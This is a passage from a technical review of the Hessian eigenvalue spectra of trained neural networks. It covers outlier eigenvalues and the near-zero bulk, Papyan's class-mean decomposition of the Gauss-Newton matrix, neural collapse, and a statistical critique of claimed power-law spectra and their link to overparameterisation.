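- Adding the same constant to all ten outgoing weights of a hidden unit shifts all ten scores equally, so the loss stays the same.
- Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

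Arjevani worked out how far such effects go in the two-blob problem, using the loss averaged over the entire data distribution, which is equivalent to unlimited data. The rank bound then does not force any eigenvalue to be zero. Yet in the smallest network, with 18 parameters, 12 Hessian eigenvalues are exactly zero at the solutions that Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, consistently reached. In wider networks Adam found copies of the same solutions, and the extra parameters added more flat directions. This supports the first part of the conjecture and shows that the near-zero bulk does not depend on having too few examples.

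The second part is harder to reconcile with the rank bound, which depends on the data through N and K. Increasing the number of clusters from 2 to 50 raises the limit on the rank of G from N to 49N. Quadrupling the MNIST sample would raise the limit from 9,000 to 36,000. That exceeds the 23,860 parameters of the width-30 network, so the bound would no longer guarantee that network any zero eigenvalues. Changing the data can therefore change the bulk as well as the outliers. The conjecture is most plausible for changes that leave N and K fixed, such as moving clusters closer together.

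### Step size and scaling also move the outliers

Even with fixed data, the large eigenvalues depend on how the network trains. Sagun and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 1,000 MNIST images, using batches of either 10 or 512. The number of outlier eigenvalues was the same, but they were larger with batches of 512.

The shared step size in the width experiment is a possible confounder. Near a minimum, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. The sharpness (the largest eigenvalue) often rises during training until it is close to 2/η. If the four MNIST networks reached this threshold, the shared step size would have made their sharpness about the same at every width.

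*Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (Noci, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) compares two rules for scaling a network as it widens. μP adjusts the outputs and the step size so that the hidden layers keep learning at any width, whereas under neural tangent kernel (NTK) scaling, training barely changes the hidden layers of very wide networks. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the sharpness (the largest Hessian eigenvalue) relative to the step size η followed nearly the same curve at every width under μP and approached the 2/η threshold. Under NTK scaling it fell as the network widened. On fixed data, then, widening leaves the largest eigenvalues unchanged only under some scaling rules.

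Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, derived a case where width has no effect. For a deep linear network with L weight matrices trained with squared loss, the sharpness at a perfect fit is

λ_max = L · a^(1/L) · b^(1 − 1/L).

Here a is the variance of the inputs, which must be the same in every direction, and b is the share of examples in the largest class. The formula also assumes "balanced" weights, meaning that neighbouring layers share their nonzero singular values and the matching directions line up. With a = 1 and L = 2, ten equal classes give a sharpness of about 0.63, and a dataset with half its examples in one class gives about 1.41. Neither the width nor N appears in the formula. The dependence on class shares also held in a network with tanh units, but it broke down on raw images, whose variance differs greatly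 between directions.

The formula depends on the depth L, but the MNIST experiments never varied depth, so they cannot rule out the explanation in *Depth, Not Data* (2026) that depth is a cause of outliers.

### Networks with millions of parameters

The largest MNIST network had 55,660 parameters and was trained on 1,000 easy images. Ghorbani and colleagues measured spectra at a much larger scale, including a ResNet-32 with 460,000 parameters on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 with over 11 million on ImageNet. After the first few hundred training steps, more than 99.99 per cent of the eigenvalues were close to zero.

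The rank bound explains very little of this for ResNet-32. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, so N(K − 1) is 450,000 and the bound forces only about 2 per cent of the eigenvalues of G to be zero. In a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, the eigenvalues in a small interval around zero made up almost half the sum of the absolute eigenvalues.

Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using the mean and variance of the current batch. Ghorbani and colleagues found that large outlier eigenvalues appeared in networks without it and mostly merged back into the bulk in networks with it. This held for ResNet-32 and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. When they calculated the mean and variance from the full training set instead of each batch, the outliers returned and training slowed. The dataset stayed the same within each comparison, so it does not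 determine the outliers by itself.

The negative eigenvalues also differed. On CIFAR-10 they were much smaller than the positive ones, as in the MNIST networks. On ImageNet their absolute values summed to 0.434, almost as much as the positive eigenvalues' 0.449. Ghorbani and colleagues suspected that the earlier result came from using tiny datasets, which a network can fit almost perfectly. ResNet-18 has far fewer parameters than the roughly one billion constraints in ImageNet and does not reach zero loss, so its errors, and therefore R, can remain large.

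Ghorbani and colleagues confirmed the near-zero bulk at scale, but they compared architectures rather than widening one network step by step, so they did not repeat the 2017 test. Noci and colleagues came closest to repeating it by tracking three of the top ten eigenvalues of a convolutional network as it widened under μP. The largest stayed almost the same at every width, while the smaller ones differed in the narrower networks early in training.

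## Giving VGG11 more training examples

Sagun and colleagues widened small networks on fixed data, whereas Papyan kept the network fixed and varied the number of training examples. He trained VGG11, which has 28 million parameters, on image sets cut down to 20 sizes, from 10 to 5,000 examples per class, each about 1.4 times the previous one. At each size he tried 100 initial learning rates and kept the one that gave the lowest final test error.

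For a ten-class dataset such as CIFAR-10, four of the 20 sizes give:

| Examples per class | N | p / NK | Most nonzero eigenvalues G can have, N(K − 1) | Training steps in 350 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 28,000 | 900 | 350 |
| 136 | 1,360 | 2,059 | 12,240 | 3,850 |
| 1,351 | 13,510 | 207 | 121,590 | 37,100 |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 56 | 450,000 | 136,850 |

VGG11 is overparameterised at every training-set size, with p far above NK, so at least 98 per cent of the eigenvalues of G are always zero. The experiment can show how the spectrum responds to more data within the overparameterised regime, but not whether the pattern depends on overparameterisation.

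### Outliers from G, most of the bulk from R

Papyan compared the spectra of the Hessian, G and R for VGG11 trained on 5,000 MNIST images per class. The Hessian had about one outlier per class. G had outliers at nearly the same positions, and R had none. On training images, the bulk of the Hessian closely matched that of R, while the bulk of G was much smaller. On test images, the bulk of G was comparable to the other two, and G supplied the upper tail of the Hessian's bulk, which came from R on training images. A network that has fitted its training images gives their correct classes probabilities close to one, which shrinks G, but it remains less certain about some test images.

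R had nearly as many positive as negative eigenvalues of each size. The architecture explains part of this balance. If the batch-normalisation statistics are fixed, each output of VGG11 is linear in any single weight, except at points where a ReLU unit switches on or off. Away from those points, the output's second derivative with respect to that weight is zero, so every diagonal entry of R is zero. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so the eigenvalues of R add up to zero, as ¾ and −¾ did in the two-parameter example.

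The sizes of these eigenvalues have a heavy tail. For the R of 10,000 test images, with VGG11 trained on 1,351 MNIST images per class, Papyan fitted a density proportional to |λ|^(−2.7) over part of the range. A second method, which estimates the density of log |λ| and so resolves small eigenvalues better, gave an exponent of 2.2. If a density falls as |λ|^(−α), the k-th largest eigenvalue falls as k^(−s), where s = 1/(α − 1). If both curves are densities of |λ|, s is therefore 0.59 by the first method and 0.83 by the second, a wide gap for a single matrix.

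Each fit explained 99 per cent of the variation in the plotted curve, but many curves look straight over part of a log-log plot. The KS distance is a stricter test, and researchers later applied it to networks trained on 600 to 6,000 examples. Papyan's measurement is still strong evidence against the semicircle law that Pennington and Bahri assumed for R, because a semicircle ends abruptly and has no tail.

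Small eigenvalues may also come from sources other than R. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, start from a linear network, where multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse leaves the output unchanged, so the loss is flat along these directions. ReLU units break most of these symmetries, but only weakly, so the flat directions gain a little curvature. They tested this in a two-layer network that fits its targets exactly, so that R is zero, with the loss averaged over all possible inputs. As they gradually changed the units from linear to ReLU, the eigenvalues that had been zero grew with the square of the nonlinearity.

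They also trained a fully connected network with 410,880 parameters on CIFAR-10. With 50,000 images, N(K − 1) is 450,000, which exceeds the number of parameters, so the rank bound forces no zeros in G. They rescaled the images so that 100 input directions dominated, which gave the linear version of the network 100 × 9 = 900 directions of substantial curvature. The 5,000 leading Hessian eigenvectors of the ReLU network covered 95 per cent of that 900-dimensional space. The other 400,000 or so eigenvectors must therefore lie almost entirely in directions that are flat, or nearly flat, in the linear network. This explanation of the bulk is compatible with Papyan's, because the symmetries determine which directions would be flat, and both R and the nonlinearity can add small curvature there.

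### Three levels inside G

G has outliers because of how it is built from gradients. For softmax cross-entropy, the output matrix can be written as

diag(q) − qqᵀ = Σ_c′ q_c′ (q − e_c′)(q − e_c′)ᵀ,

where e_c′ has a 1 in position c′ and zeros elsewhere. The vector q − e_c′ is the error the network would make on this example if the correct label were c′. Multiplying it by the output derivatives gives the gradient g_c′ that the example would have with that label. G is then an average over examples of

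Σ_c′ q_c′ g_c′ g_c′ᵀ.

An image of a 4 contributes ten gradients, one for its true label and one for each of the nine other labels, each weighted by the probability the network gives that label. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* calls these extended gradients.

Papyan sorted these gradients by true class c and possible label c′, which makes K² groups. The average of each group is a class-pair mean, and the average of a class's pair means over the wrong labels is its class mean. For any set of vectors, the average outer product equals the outer product of the mean plus the covariance around it. Applying this rule twice splits G into three main parts:

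- The class means contribute at most K nonzero eigenvalues, or 10 for ten classes.
- The spread of the pair means around their class mean contributes at most K(K − 2). Each class has K − 1 pair means with wrong labels, and their weighted deviations from the class mean add up to zero, which leaves K − 2 independent directions. For ten classes the limit is 80.
- The spread of individual gradients around their pair mean supplies the rest, and this part grows with the number of examples.

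A fourth part, from the gradients with the true label, is negligible. For any example, the errors q − e_c′ weighted by the probabilities q_c′ add up to zero, so the ten weighted gradients do too. The mean gradient with the true label therefore points exactly opposite to the class mean. This part adds curvature only along the class means, in proportion to the ratio of the probability on wrong labels to the probability on the right one. If the network gives the right label 99 per cent probability on average, the added curvature is about 1 per cent of the class-mean part.

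Papyan tested the attribution by subtracting parts of G for VGG11 trained on 136 CIFAR-10 images per class. Removing the class-mean part eliminated the outliers, and removing either the pair-mean part or the within-pair part eliminated one of the two bulks. In *Traces*, he named the eigenvalues from the pair means the mini-bulk, which lies between the outliers and the main bulk. He also split the outliers into one very large eigenvalue, due to the mean of all the gradients, and K − 1 smaller ones, due to differences between the classes.

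The number of outliers and mini-bulk eigenvalues therefore depends on K, while the main bulk of G can grow with N. Besides the 90 nonzero eigenvalues from the means, G can have up to 810 in its main bulk with 10 examples per class, and up to 449,910 with 5,000 per class. In the width experiment, extra parameters likewise left the number of outliers unchanged, but they added eigenvalues near zero.

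The class means also predict the sizes of the outliers. Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, trained three architectures on three datasets at the same 20 sample sizes, with 100 step sizes each, for 18,000 runs in total. He computed the eigenvalues of a K-by-K matrix of inner products between class means, a small calculation for ten classes, and compared them with the outliers of G. The predictions were always slightly too low, because G is the class-mean part plus matrices without negative eigenvalues, and adding such a matrix can never reduce an eigenvalue. The gap stayed small across datasets, architectures and sample sizes.

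The same grouping appeared on ImageNet, where Papyan trained VGG16 and ResNet50, one on 600 images per class and the other on the full dataset. These runs had about 600 million and over a billion fitting constraints, while VGG16 has about 138 million parameters and ResNet50 about 26 million, so neither was overparameterised by count. The pair means first clustered by the possible label c′, then switched to clustering by true class around epoch 10 for VGG16 and epoch 18 for ResNet50. The evidence is a two-dimensional projection of ten randomly chosen classes, which shows the grouping that produces outliers but not the outliers themselves.

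In *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, Liao and Kyrillidis (2026) checked the directions of the outliers as well as their sizes. They subtracted the overall average gradient from each class's average gradient, which leaves K − 1 independent directions for K classes. In a fully connected network on MNIST and a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, these nine directions matched the top nine Hessian eigenvectors almost perfectly. The space they span also moved little as the parameters changed. The space spanned by the top 5, 10, 15 or 20 eigenvectors was less stable.

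A three-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation was the exception. Its top eigenvectors appeared stable between checkpoints, but not after Liao and Kyrillidis corrected for how far the parameters had moved. It also lacked the clear gap after the ninth eigenvalue that the other two networks had. Ghorbani and colleagues had found that batch normalisation merges outliers into the bulk, which could explain the missing gap, but so could the extra layer.

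### More epochs and more examples

Papyan followed G and R through training on CIFAR-10 at several sample sizes. He divided every eigenvalue by the edge of R's bulk, so his plots show the size of G relative to R. At a fixed sample size, G grew to a peak and then shrank until it was negligible beside R. The peak came at the epoch where the training error began to fall more slowly.

Rising confidence cannot fully explain this decline. With two classes and probability δ on the wrong one, the weight on the curvature in G is δ(1 − δ) and the errors in R have size δ. Both go to zero at the same rate as δ shrinks, so the ratio of G to R must also depend on how the derivatives of the outputs change. The outliers come from G and lie outside R's bulk only while G is large enough, so whether a plot shows them depends on when during training the researcher measured the spectrum.

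The mini-bulk and the main bulk within G separated when Papyan trained for more epochs at a fixed sample size, and moved closer together when he added examples at a fixed epoch.

That second comparison also changes the number of training steps. With 10 examples per class, all 100 images fit in one batch of 128, so an epoch is a single step. With 5,000 per class, an epoch is 391 steps. Longer training pushes the bulks apart, whereas extra data brought them closer together, so the additional steps probably made the effect of the data look smaller than it was. Papyan also chose the step size separately for each sample size, and differences in step size could move the bulks in either direction.

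A likely explanation is that a larger training set is more varied and harder to fit. The gradients within a class-pair group then differ more, which enlarges the main bulk relative to the mini-bulk. Training has the opposite effect because it makes the examples of a class more alike.

### How sampling noise changes a measured spectrum

Even at fixed parameters, the Hessian's spectrum depends on the number of examples used to compute it. Suppose the loss on one example has curvature 2 along only one direction, and the loss on another has curvature 2 along only a perpendicular direction, with no curvature elsewhere. Each example's Hessian has a largest eigenvalue of 2, but the average of the two Hessians has two eigenvalues of 1. In general, the largest eigenvalue of an average of Hessians is at most the average of their largest eigenvalues. The Hessian of a random batch therefore has, on average,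 a largest eigenvalue at least as large as that of the full training set, and a smallest eigenvalue at least as low.

Granziol (2020), in *Curvature is Key*, used random matrix theory to estimate the size of this effect. In a simple version of the model, the Hessian measured on b examples is the true one plus a random symmetric matrix whose entries are independent with variance σ²/b. By Wigner's semicircle law, the eigenvalues of the noise fill the interval from −2t to 2t, where

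t = σ√(p/b).

The width of this interval grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the number of examples. A true outlier λ changes too. Let m(z) be the average of 1/(z − μ) over the noise eigenvalues μ, for which the semicircle law gives z = 1/m + t²m. If the outlier's eigenvector points in a random direction relative to the noise, the measured outlier is the z at which m(z) = 1/λ, so it appears at

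λ + t²/λ, provided λ > t.

If λ is below t, the outlier disappears into the bulk, so sampling noise alone can produce an outlier transition.

The same formula applies to a training set of N examples drawn from a larger population, with N in place of b. For VGG11's 28 million parameters, t is 529σ when N = 100 and 24σ when N = 50,000. With N = 100, a true outlier of size 100σ would be invisible because the edge of the noise bulk is at about 1,058σ. The outlier would appear at about 121σ with N = 13,510 and at about 106σ with N = 50,000. More data would make the outlier visible and bring its measured size down towards the true value, even though the curvature of the true loss had not changed.

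These numbers indicate the direction of the effect but not its size, because the entries of real Hessian noise are not independent. A Gauss-Newton matrix from 100 examples has at most 900 nonzero eigenvalues, whereas the semicircle law would spread 28 million over a half-ellipse. *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* found that measured spectra deviate strongly from both the semicircle and the Marchenko-Pastur law, even after allowing for outliers.

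When p is far above N, the model predicts large changes as data are added. Granziol tested this by enlarging the training set 100-fold with augmentation, adding altered copies of the images. The extreme eigenvalues shrank only slightly, which reversed a conclusion from earlier work by Granziol and colleagues. The formula predicts that t falls by a factor of ten with 100 times as many independent examples, but altered copies of the same images are far from independent. The test therefore suggests that sampling noise is smaller than the model implies, but it does not measure the effect of 100 times as many new images.

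Papyan's experiment cannot separate this noise from the effects of training because he retrained the network at every sample size, which changed the weights along with the data. His comparison of training and test Hessians uses one set of weights, but the network had fitted only the training images. Computing one trained network's Hessian on random subsets of different sizes would isolate the noise.

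### Neural collapse as a cause of the outliers

The class means predict the outliers, but this doesn't explain why training makes gradients cluster by class. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *Unifying Low Dimensional Observations in Deep Learning*, attribute the clustering to neural collapse. In a well-trained classifier, the last-hidden-layer activations for all examples of a class converge to a single vector, and the vectors of different classes spread out evenly. In deep neural collapse, the same happens in earlier layers.

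Garrod and Keating proved the connection in an unconstrained feature model, which assumes that most of the network can map each training example to any activation vector and puts L linear layers on top. They minimised squared loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights and activations. The Hessian with respect to a single linear layer's weights is a Kronecker product, the matrix formed by multiplying every entry of one matrix by the whole of another. One factor is the average outer product of the activations entering the layer, and the other depends only on the weights above it. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the products of each eigenvalue of one factor with each eigenvalue of the other.

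With complete collapse, the incoming activations take only K distinct values, so the first factor has K nonzero eigenvalues. The second also has K, one for each output. The layer's Hessian therefore has exactly K² nonzero eigenvalues, whatever the layer's width (as long as it is at least K) and however many examples there are. When the penalty is weak, each one is approximately

(1/K) · (N/K)^(−1/(L + 1)).

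With four linear layers, raising the number of examples per class from 10 to 5,000 would leave the number of outliers the same and make each about 3.5 times smaller.

In a model with four classes, Garrod and Keating observed the predicted 16 outliers converging to a common value. They also trained a ResNet-20 followed by four linear layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the eigenvectors of one linear layer's Hessian approached the predicted combinations of class means. The match was noisier on CIFAR-10, which they attributed to the network being less overparameterised for that harder dataset.

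The model reproduces only part of Papyan's hierarchy. All K² eigenvalues are equal, so the outliers are not separate from the mini-bulk. Garrod and Keating attribute this to the squared loss, and they recover the mini-bulk in a version with cross-entropy. The model cannot explain the main bulk either. The within-pair part of G is exactly zero because no variation is left within a class, and a linear layer's own Hessian has no R. For the Hessian of the whole network, Garrod and Keating's theorem holds only in the limit of infinite depth and requires the last layers to greatly outnumber the others.

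Assuming that a network can place every training example anywhere in activation space is a strong form of overparameterisation, defined by what the network can fit rather than by whether p exceeds NK. Under this assumption, neural collapse is sufficient to produce outliers, but not necessary. Sagun and colleagues' network of width 10 had fewer parameters than fitting constraints, yet it had the same outliers as their wider networks. Liao and Mahoney's logistic regression produced an outlier with no hidden layer to collapse.

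## Testing for a power law across depth, width and training-set size

Outliers do not require p > NK, but a power-law spectrum may require overparameterisation. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that the largest Hessian eigenvalues of many trained networks follow a power law, which disappeared when the networks were too shallow or too narrow. It concluded that "overparameterization is necessary for the power-law spectrum in deep learning". A later version of this work, *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), extends it to language models. Its abstract puts the link more loosely, saying that power-law spectra "critically relate to" overparameterisation.

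### Fitting a power law to 1,000 eigenvalues

For most networks, Xie and colleagues took the 1,000 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, which they computed with the Lanczos method. Power iteration, an alternative that finds the largest eigenvalues by repeated multiplication, gave nearly the same values. They then fitted a density proportional to λ^(−α) to everything above a cutoff λ_c, the smallest of the 1,000. With n eigenvalues, the best-fitting exponent is

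α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_c),

and the exponent s for the ranked eigenvalues is again 1/(α − 1). For LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on MNIST, α was 1.991 and s was 1.009. Under that fit the tenth eigenvalue is about a tenth of the first.

The formula returns an exponent for any list of numbers, so Xie and colleagues checked the fit with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. The fitted power law predicts that a share 1 − (λ_c/λ)^(α − 1) of the eigenvalues lies below any value λ. The KS distance is the largest gap between this prediction and the actual share. If the n eigenvalues were independent draws from a power law known in advance, the gap would exceed 1.36/√n only 5 per cent of the time. For n = 1,000 this critical value is 0.0430, and a fit passes if its KS distance is smaller. Xie and colleagues reverse this rule in one sentence but apply it correctly in their tables.

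LeNet failed the power-law test before training, with a distance of 0.0796, and passed afterwards, with 0.0090. It also passed on MNIST with all eleven optimisers Xie and colleagues tried, at distances between 0.0089 and 0.0164. Every untrained network they tested failed, so the power law comes from training, not from the architecture alone. Trained networks passed on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Avila, a dataset with ten measurements of the page layout of medieval manuscripts.

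The evidence is weaker for ResNet-18, because limited GPU memory restricted Xie and colleagues to its top 50 eigenvalues. With only 50, the critical value is about four times higher, and one ResNet-18 passed with a distance of 0.168. Their tables use a critical value of 0.176 for 50 eigenvalues, whereas the formula gives 0.192, but the difference does not change any test result.

### Changing the depth and width

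The fully connected networks trained on all 60,000 MNIST images, so there were NK = 600,000 fitting constraints. Hidden layers had 100 units except where Xie and colleagues varied the width.

| Network | Parameters p | p / NK | Share of spectrum tested | KS distance | Passes at 0.0430? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer | 7,850 | 0.01 | 12.7% | 0.241 | no |
| Two-layer, width 10 | 7,960 | 0.01 | 12.6% | 0.149 | no |
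| Two-layer, width 20 | 15,910 | 0.03 | 6.3% | 0.185 | no |
| Two-layer, width 30 | 23,860 | 0.04 | 4.2% | 0.0656 | no |
| Two-layer, width 50 | 39,760 | 0.07 | 2.5% | 0.0187 | yes |
| Two-layer, width 70 | 55,660 | 0.09 | 1.8% | 0.0376 | yes |
| Two-layer, width 100 | 79,510 | 0.13 | 1.3% | 0.0112 | yes |
| Four-layer | 99,710 | 0.17 | 1.0% | 0.0141 | yes |
| Four-layer linear | 99,710 | 0.17 | 1.0% | 0.122 | no |
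| Four-layer linear with batch normalisation | about 100,000 | 0.17 | 1.0% | 0.0411 | yes |

The parameter counts assume that "two-layer" means two weight matrices (one hidden layer) and that the linear networks have the same widths as the others. If the layer number in each name refers to hidden layers instead, the two-layer networks would have 1 to 13 per cent more parameters, the four-layer network about 10 per cent more, and the one-layer network 79,510 instead of 7,850.

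The power law appears somewhere between widths 30 and 50. Xie and colleagues describe the change as gradual, with the log-log plot straightening as the network widens. The distances do not fall steadily, as they are larger at width 20 than at 10 and larger at 70 than at 50. The tables give one fit per width and no spread across repeated runs, so they do not establish a precise critical width.

Part of the width effect may come from the choice of cutoff. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, the standard reference on testing for power laws, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) note that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range. More often it holds only above some minimum value, which must be estimated from the data. Xie and colleagues always used the top 1,000 eigenvalues. These are the top 1.3 per cent of the spectrum at width 100 but the top 12.6 per cent at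 width 10, which reaches much further towards the bulk. A fairer comparison would also fit the top 100 or so eigenvalues of the narrowest network.

Sagun and colleagues' earlier result, that the top 120 eigenvalues kept their shape from width 10 to width 70, is compatible with this one. They trained on 1,000 images and compared curves by eye. The outliers can stay the same at every width while the next several hundred eigenvalues bend away from a straight line.

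The depth comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of parameters either. If the one-layer network has no hidden layer, it is softmax regression, and adding a hidden layer multiplies its parameters by ten. If it has one hidden layer, it has nearly as many parameters as the two-layer network that passed the test, so it must have failed for some reason other than the number of parameters.

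The linear networks give a cleaner comparison, because replacing the ReLU units of a four-layer network with linear ones leaves the number of parameters unchanged. The distance was 0.0127 with ReLU and 0.122 without it. A product of weight matrices is itself a single matrix, so a linear network can represent only the functions that softmax regression can, however many parameters it has. The result therefore fits a looser version of the claim, based on "model capacity", which Xie and colleagues sometimes write of as an alternative to overparameterisation. But a linear network with batch normalisation passed the test, with a distance of 0.0411, just under the critical value. This does not fit the looser version as well, because batch normalisation only shifts and rescales signals by fixed amounts once training ends, so the network still computes a linear function.

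### Changing the data, the batch size and the labels

Xie and colleagues also trained LeNet on subsets of MNIST. Common versions of LeNet have 44,426 or 61,706 parameters, depending on whether the images are padded with blank pixels, so the table gives a range for p/NK.

| Training examples N | p / NK | KS distance | Fitted s | Passes at 0.0430? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.4 to 10.3 | 0.205 | – | no |
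| 800 | 5.6 to 7.7 | 0.0399 | 1.00 | yes |
| 1,000 | 4.4 to 6.2 | 0.0198 | 0.89 | yes |
| 3,000 | 1.5 to 2.1 | 0.0159 | 0.92 | yes |
| 6,000 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.0151 | 1.00 | yes |
| 60,000 | 0.07 to 0.10 | 0.0090 | 1.01 | yes |

Removing training data makes a network more overparameterised, as measured by the ratio of parameters to training examples. The only network in the table that fails the power-law test is therefore the most overparameterised, and the one with the closest fit is the least overparameterised. Xie and colleagues noticed that the spectrum at 600 examples has many sharp directions, "similarly to underparameterized models", which is the opposite of what would be expected from that ratio.

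Two features of the experiment make the failure hard to interpret. Xie and colleagues computed these Hessians on the test images, to evaluate every network on the same data. A network trained on 600 images makes more mistakes on new images than one trained on 6,000, and those mistakes change both G and R. The missing power law may therefore reflect poor generalisation rather than the curvature of the training loss. The networks also trained for different numbers of steps. If each trained for the standard 50 epochs with batches of 128, the smallest set gave 250 steps and the full set 23,450.

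The batch-size experiment kept the network and the data fixed. LeNet on MNIST passed the power-law test with batches of 128, 512 and 640 examples but failed at 768, as its distance rose from 0.0125 at 640 to 0.278. Increasing the batch size from 640 to 768 only reduces the number of steps over 50 epochs from about 4,700 to 3,950. Every larger batch size also failed, with distances fluctuating between 0.094 and 0.249.

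Xie and colleagues divide the results into three phases. In the first, moderately large batches give larger eigenvalues but preserve the power law. In the second, the power law is gone and the spectrum resembles that of a network they call underparameterised. In the third, with nearly the whole training set in one batch, training has barely reduced the loss and the spectrum resembles that of an untrained network. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 also lost the power law between batch sizes of 1,152 and 1,280, where the distance rose from 0.060 to 0.331. It has about 11 million parameters for 500,000 fitting constraints, so it was still overparameterised by a factor of about 22 when the power law disappeared.

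Wrong labels also removed the power law. LeNet's distance was 0.180 with 40 per cent of the MNIST labels changed and 0.157 with 80 per cent changed. Shuffling all the labels gave 0.0482, which narrowly failed the test. In the shuffled-label spectrum, Xie and colleagues saw a few dozen large outliers, followed by eigenvalues that still fell along a straight line. Replacing the images with Gaussian noise and shuffling the labels gave a very similar spectrum.

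### Is overparameterisation necessary?

Finding a power law in even one network that is not overparameterised would refute the claim that overparameterisation is necessary for a power law. Overparameterised networks without a power law, such as LeNet trained on 600 images or ResNet-18 trained with large batches, show only that overparameterisation is not sufficient.

If overparameterisation means p > NK, the claim fails on Xie and colleagues' own results. None of the fully connected networks in the table has more parameters than constraints, yet five of them pass the power-law test. LeNet on the full MNIST set has at most about a tenth as many parameters as constraints, and it passes with the second-smallest distance among its runs with plain or momentum gradient descent. On CIFAR-100, LeNet has about 70,000 parameters and 5 million constraints, and it still passes, though less comfortably,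 with a distance of 0.0315.

The weaker condition, p > N, also fails. The two-layer network of width 50 has about 40,000 parameters (about 42,000 if it has two hidden layers) for 60,000 images, and its distance is 0.0187.

The third meaning, that training reaches a perfect fit, comes closer to what Xie and colleagues found. Narrow networks and linear networks have trouble fitting MNIST, and wrong labels make the task harder for the same LeNet, as Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found when they compared true and random labels. There are two exceptions. LeNet trained on 600 images should fit them easily, yet it failed the power-law test. LeNet on CIFAR-100 passed, although it probably cannot fit all 50,000 training images, especially because Xie and colleagues randomly cropped and flipped them. Comparing training accuracy with the KS distances would settle the matter, but the tables do not list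 the two together.

### How much a passing KS test proves

Clauset and colleagues recommend three steps for testing a power law. The first is to estimate the exponent and the minimum value from which the law holds. The second is a goodness-of-fit test, which rules out the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less. The third is a likelihood-ratio test against rival distributions. Xie and colleagues used the recommended formula for the exponent but simplified the second step and left out the third. The formula avoids the large errors that come from fitting a straight line to a histogram. On 10,000 artificial values with a true exponent of 2.5, Clauset and colleagues obtained 2.50 from the formula, and 1.39 or 1.19 from lines through histograms.

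Their critical value is too lenient because they estimated the exponent from the same eigenvalues that they then tested. Fitting pulls the predicted curve towards the data and shrinks the gap. The size of the correction follows from a change of variable. If λ follows a power law above λ_c, then ln(λ/λ_c) follows an exponential distribution, and the 5 per cent critical value for an exponential with a fitted scale is about 1.09/√n. For 1,000 eigenvalues this is 0.035 instead of 0.043. Three MNIST passes then become failures:

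- the network of width 70, at 0.0376
- LeNet with 800 examples, at 0.0399
- the linear network with batch normalisation, at 0.0411

Clauset and colleagues prefer a 10 per cent significance level, which lowers the threshold to about 0.031, and LeNet on CIFAR-100 then narrowly fails the test. The other passes that contradict the claim, including width 50, width 100 and LeNet on the full MNIST set, remain passes under both corrections.

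The result at width 70 has a further problem. The standard error of a fitted exponent is (α − 1)/√n, which for 1,000 eigenvalues gives 0.036 at width 50 and 0.040 at width 70, but Xie and colleagues report 0.028 and 0.030. Those values would match fits to roughly 1,650 and 1,800 eigenvalues. At those sample sizes, their critical values would be 0.033 and 0.032, so width 50 would still pass but width 70 would fail. The discrepancy may just be a misprint, as the standard errors in the other rows agree with a sample of 1,000.

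All of these critical values also assume that the eigenvalues are independent, but the eigenvalues of one matrix are not. In random matrices they tend to repel each other, which spaces them more evenly than independent draws. LeNet's distance of 0.009 is a sign of this, since 1,000 independent draws from an exact power law would typically give about 0.02. A test with a threshold designed for independent draws can therefore more easily miss a real departure from a power law.

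The KS distance is also barely sensitive to outliers. With α close to 2, half of the 1,000 eigenvalues lie within a factor of 2 of the cutoff and about 900 within a factor of 10. The ten largest make up 1 per cent of the sample, so multiplying them all by 10 would change the observed share below any λ by at most 0.01, and the fitted curve by less. So a spectrum with a separate group of ten outliers can pass as a power law. This may explain why one study finds K outliers and another finds a straight line for the same kind of network trained on MNIST.

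Xie and colleagues also did not compare the power law with other heavy-tailed distributions, which fall off more slowly than an exponential. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, point out that many densities have tails that are indistinguishable from power laws in measurements. Their examples are the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the variable follows a bell curve, and the power law multiplied by a slow exponential decay. If the eigenvalues followed λ^(−2) with an exponential cut-off at 100λ_c, the best-fitting pure power law would have an exponent of about 2.10, and the gap between the two curves would be only about 0.016. With 1,000 eigenvalues, the test would usually miss the difference.

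The failures are more informative than the passes because their distances, 0.15 to 0.28, are far above any of these thresholds. The spectra of the narrowest networks, of LeNet trained on 600 images and of LeNet trained with batches of 768 therefore differ from a power law over the top 1,000 eigenvalues. Xie and colleagues report that such networks usually have many similarly large eigenvalues.

### The maximum-entropy argument

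Xie and colleagues explain the power law with the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution that satisfies a given set of constraints. They drew on Visser's *Zipf's law, power laws and maximum entropy* (2013), in which the constraint is a fixed average logarithm. Write ρ(λ) for the density of eigenvalues and m for the average of ln λ. The task is to maximise

−∫ ρ ln ρ dλ, subject to ∫ ρ dλ = 1 and ∫ ρ ln λ dλ = m.

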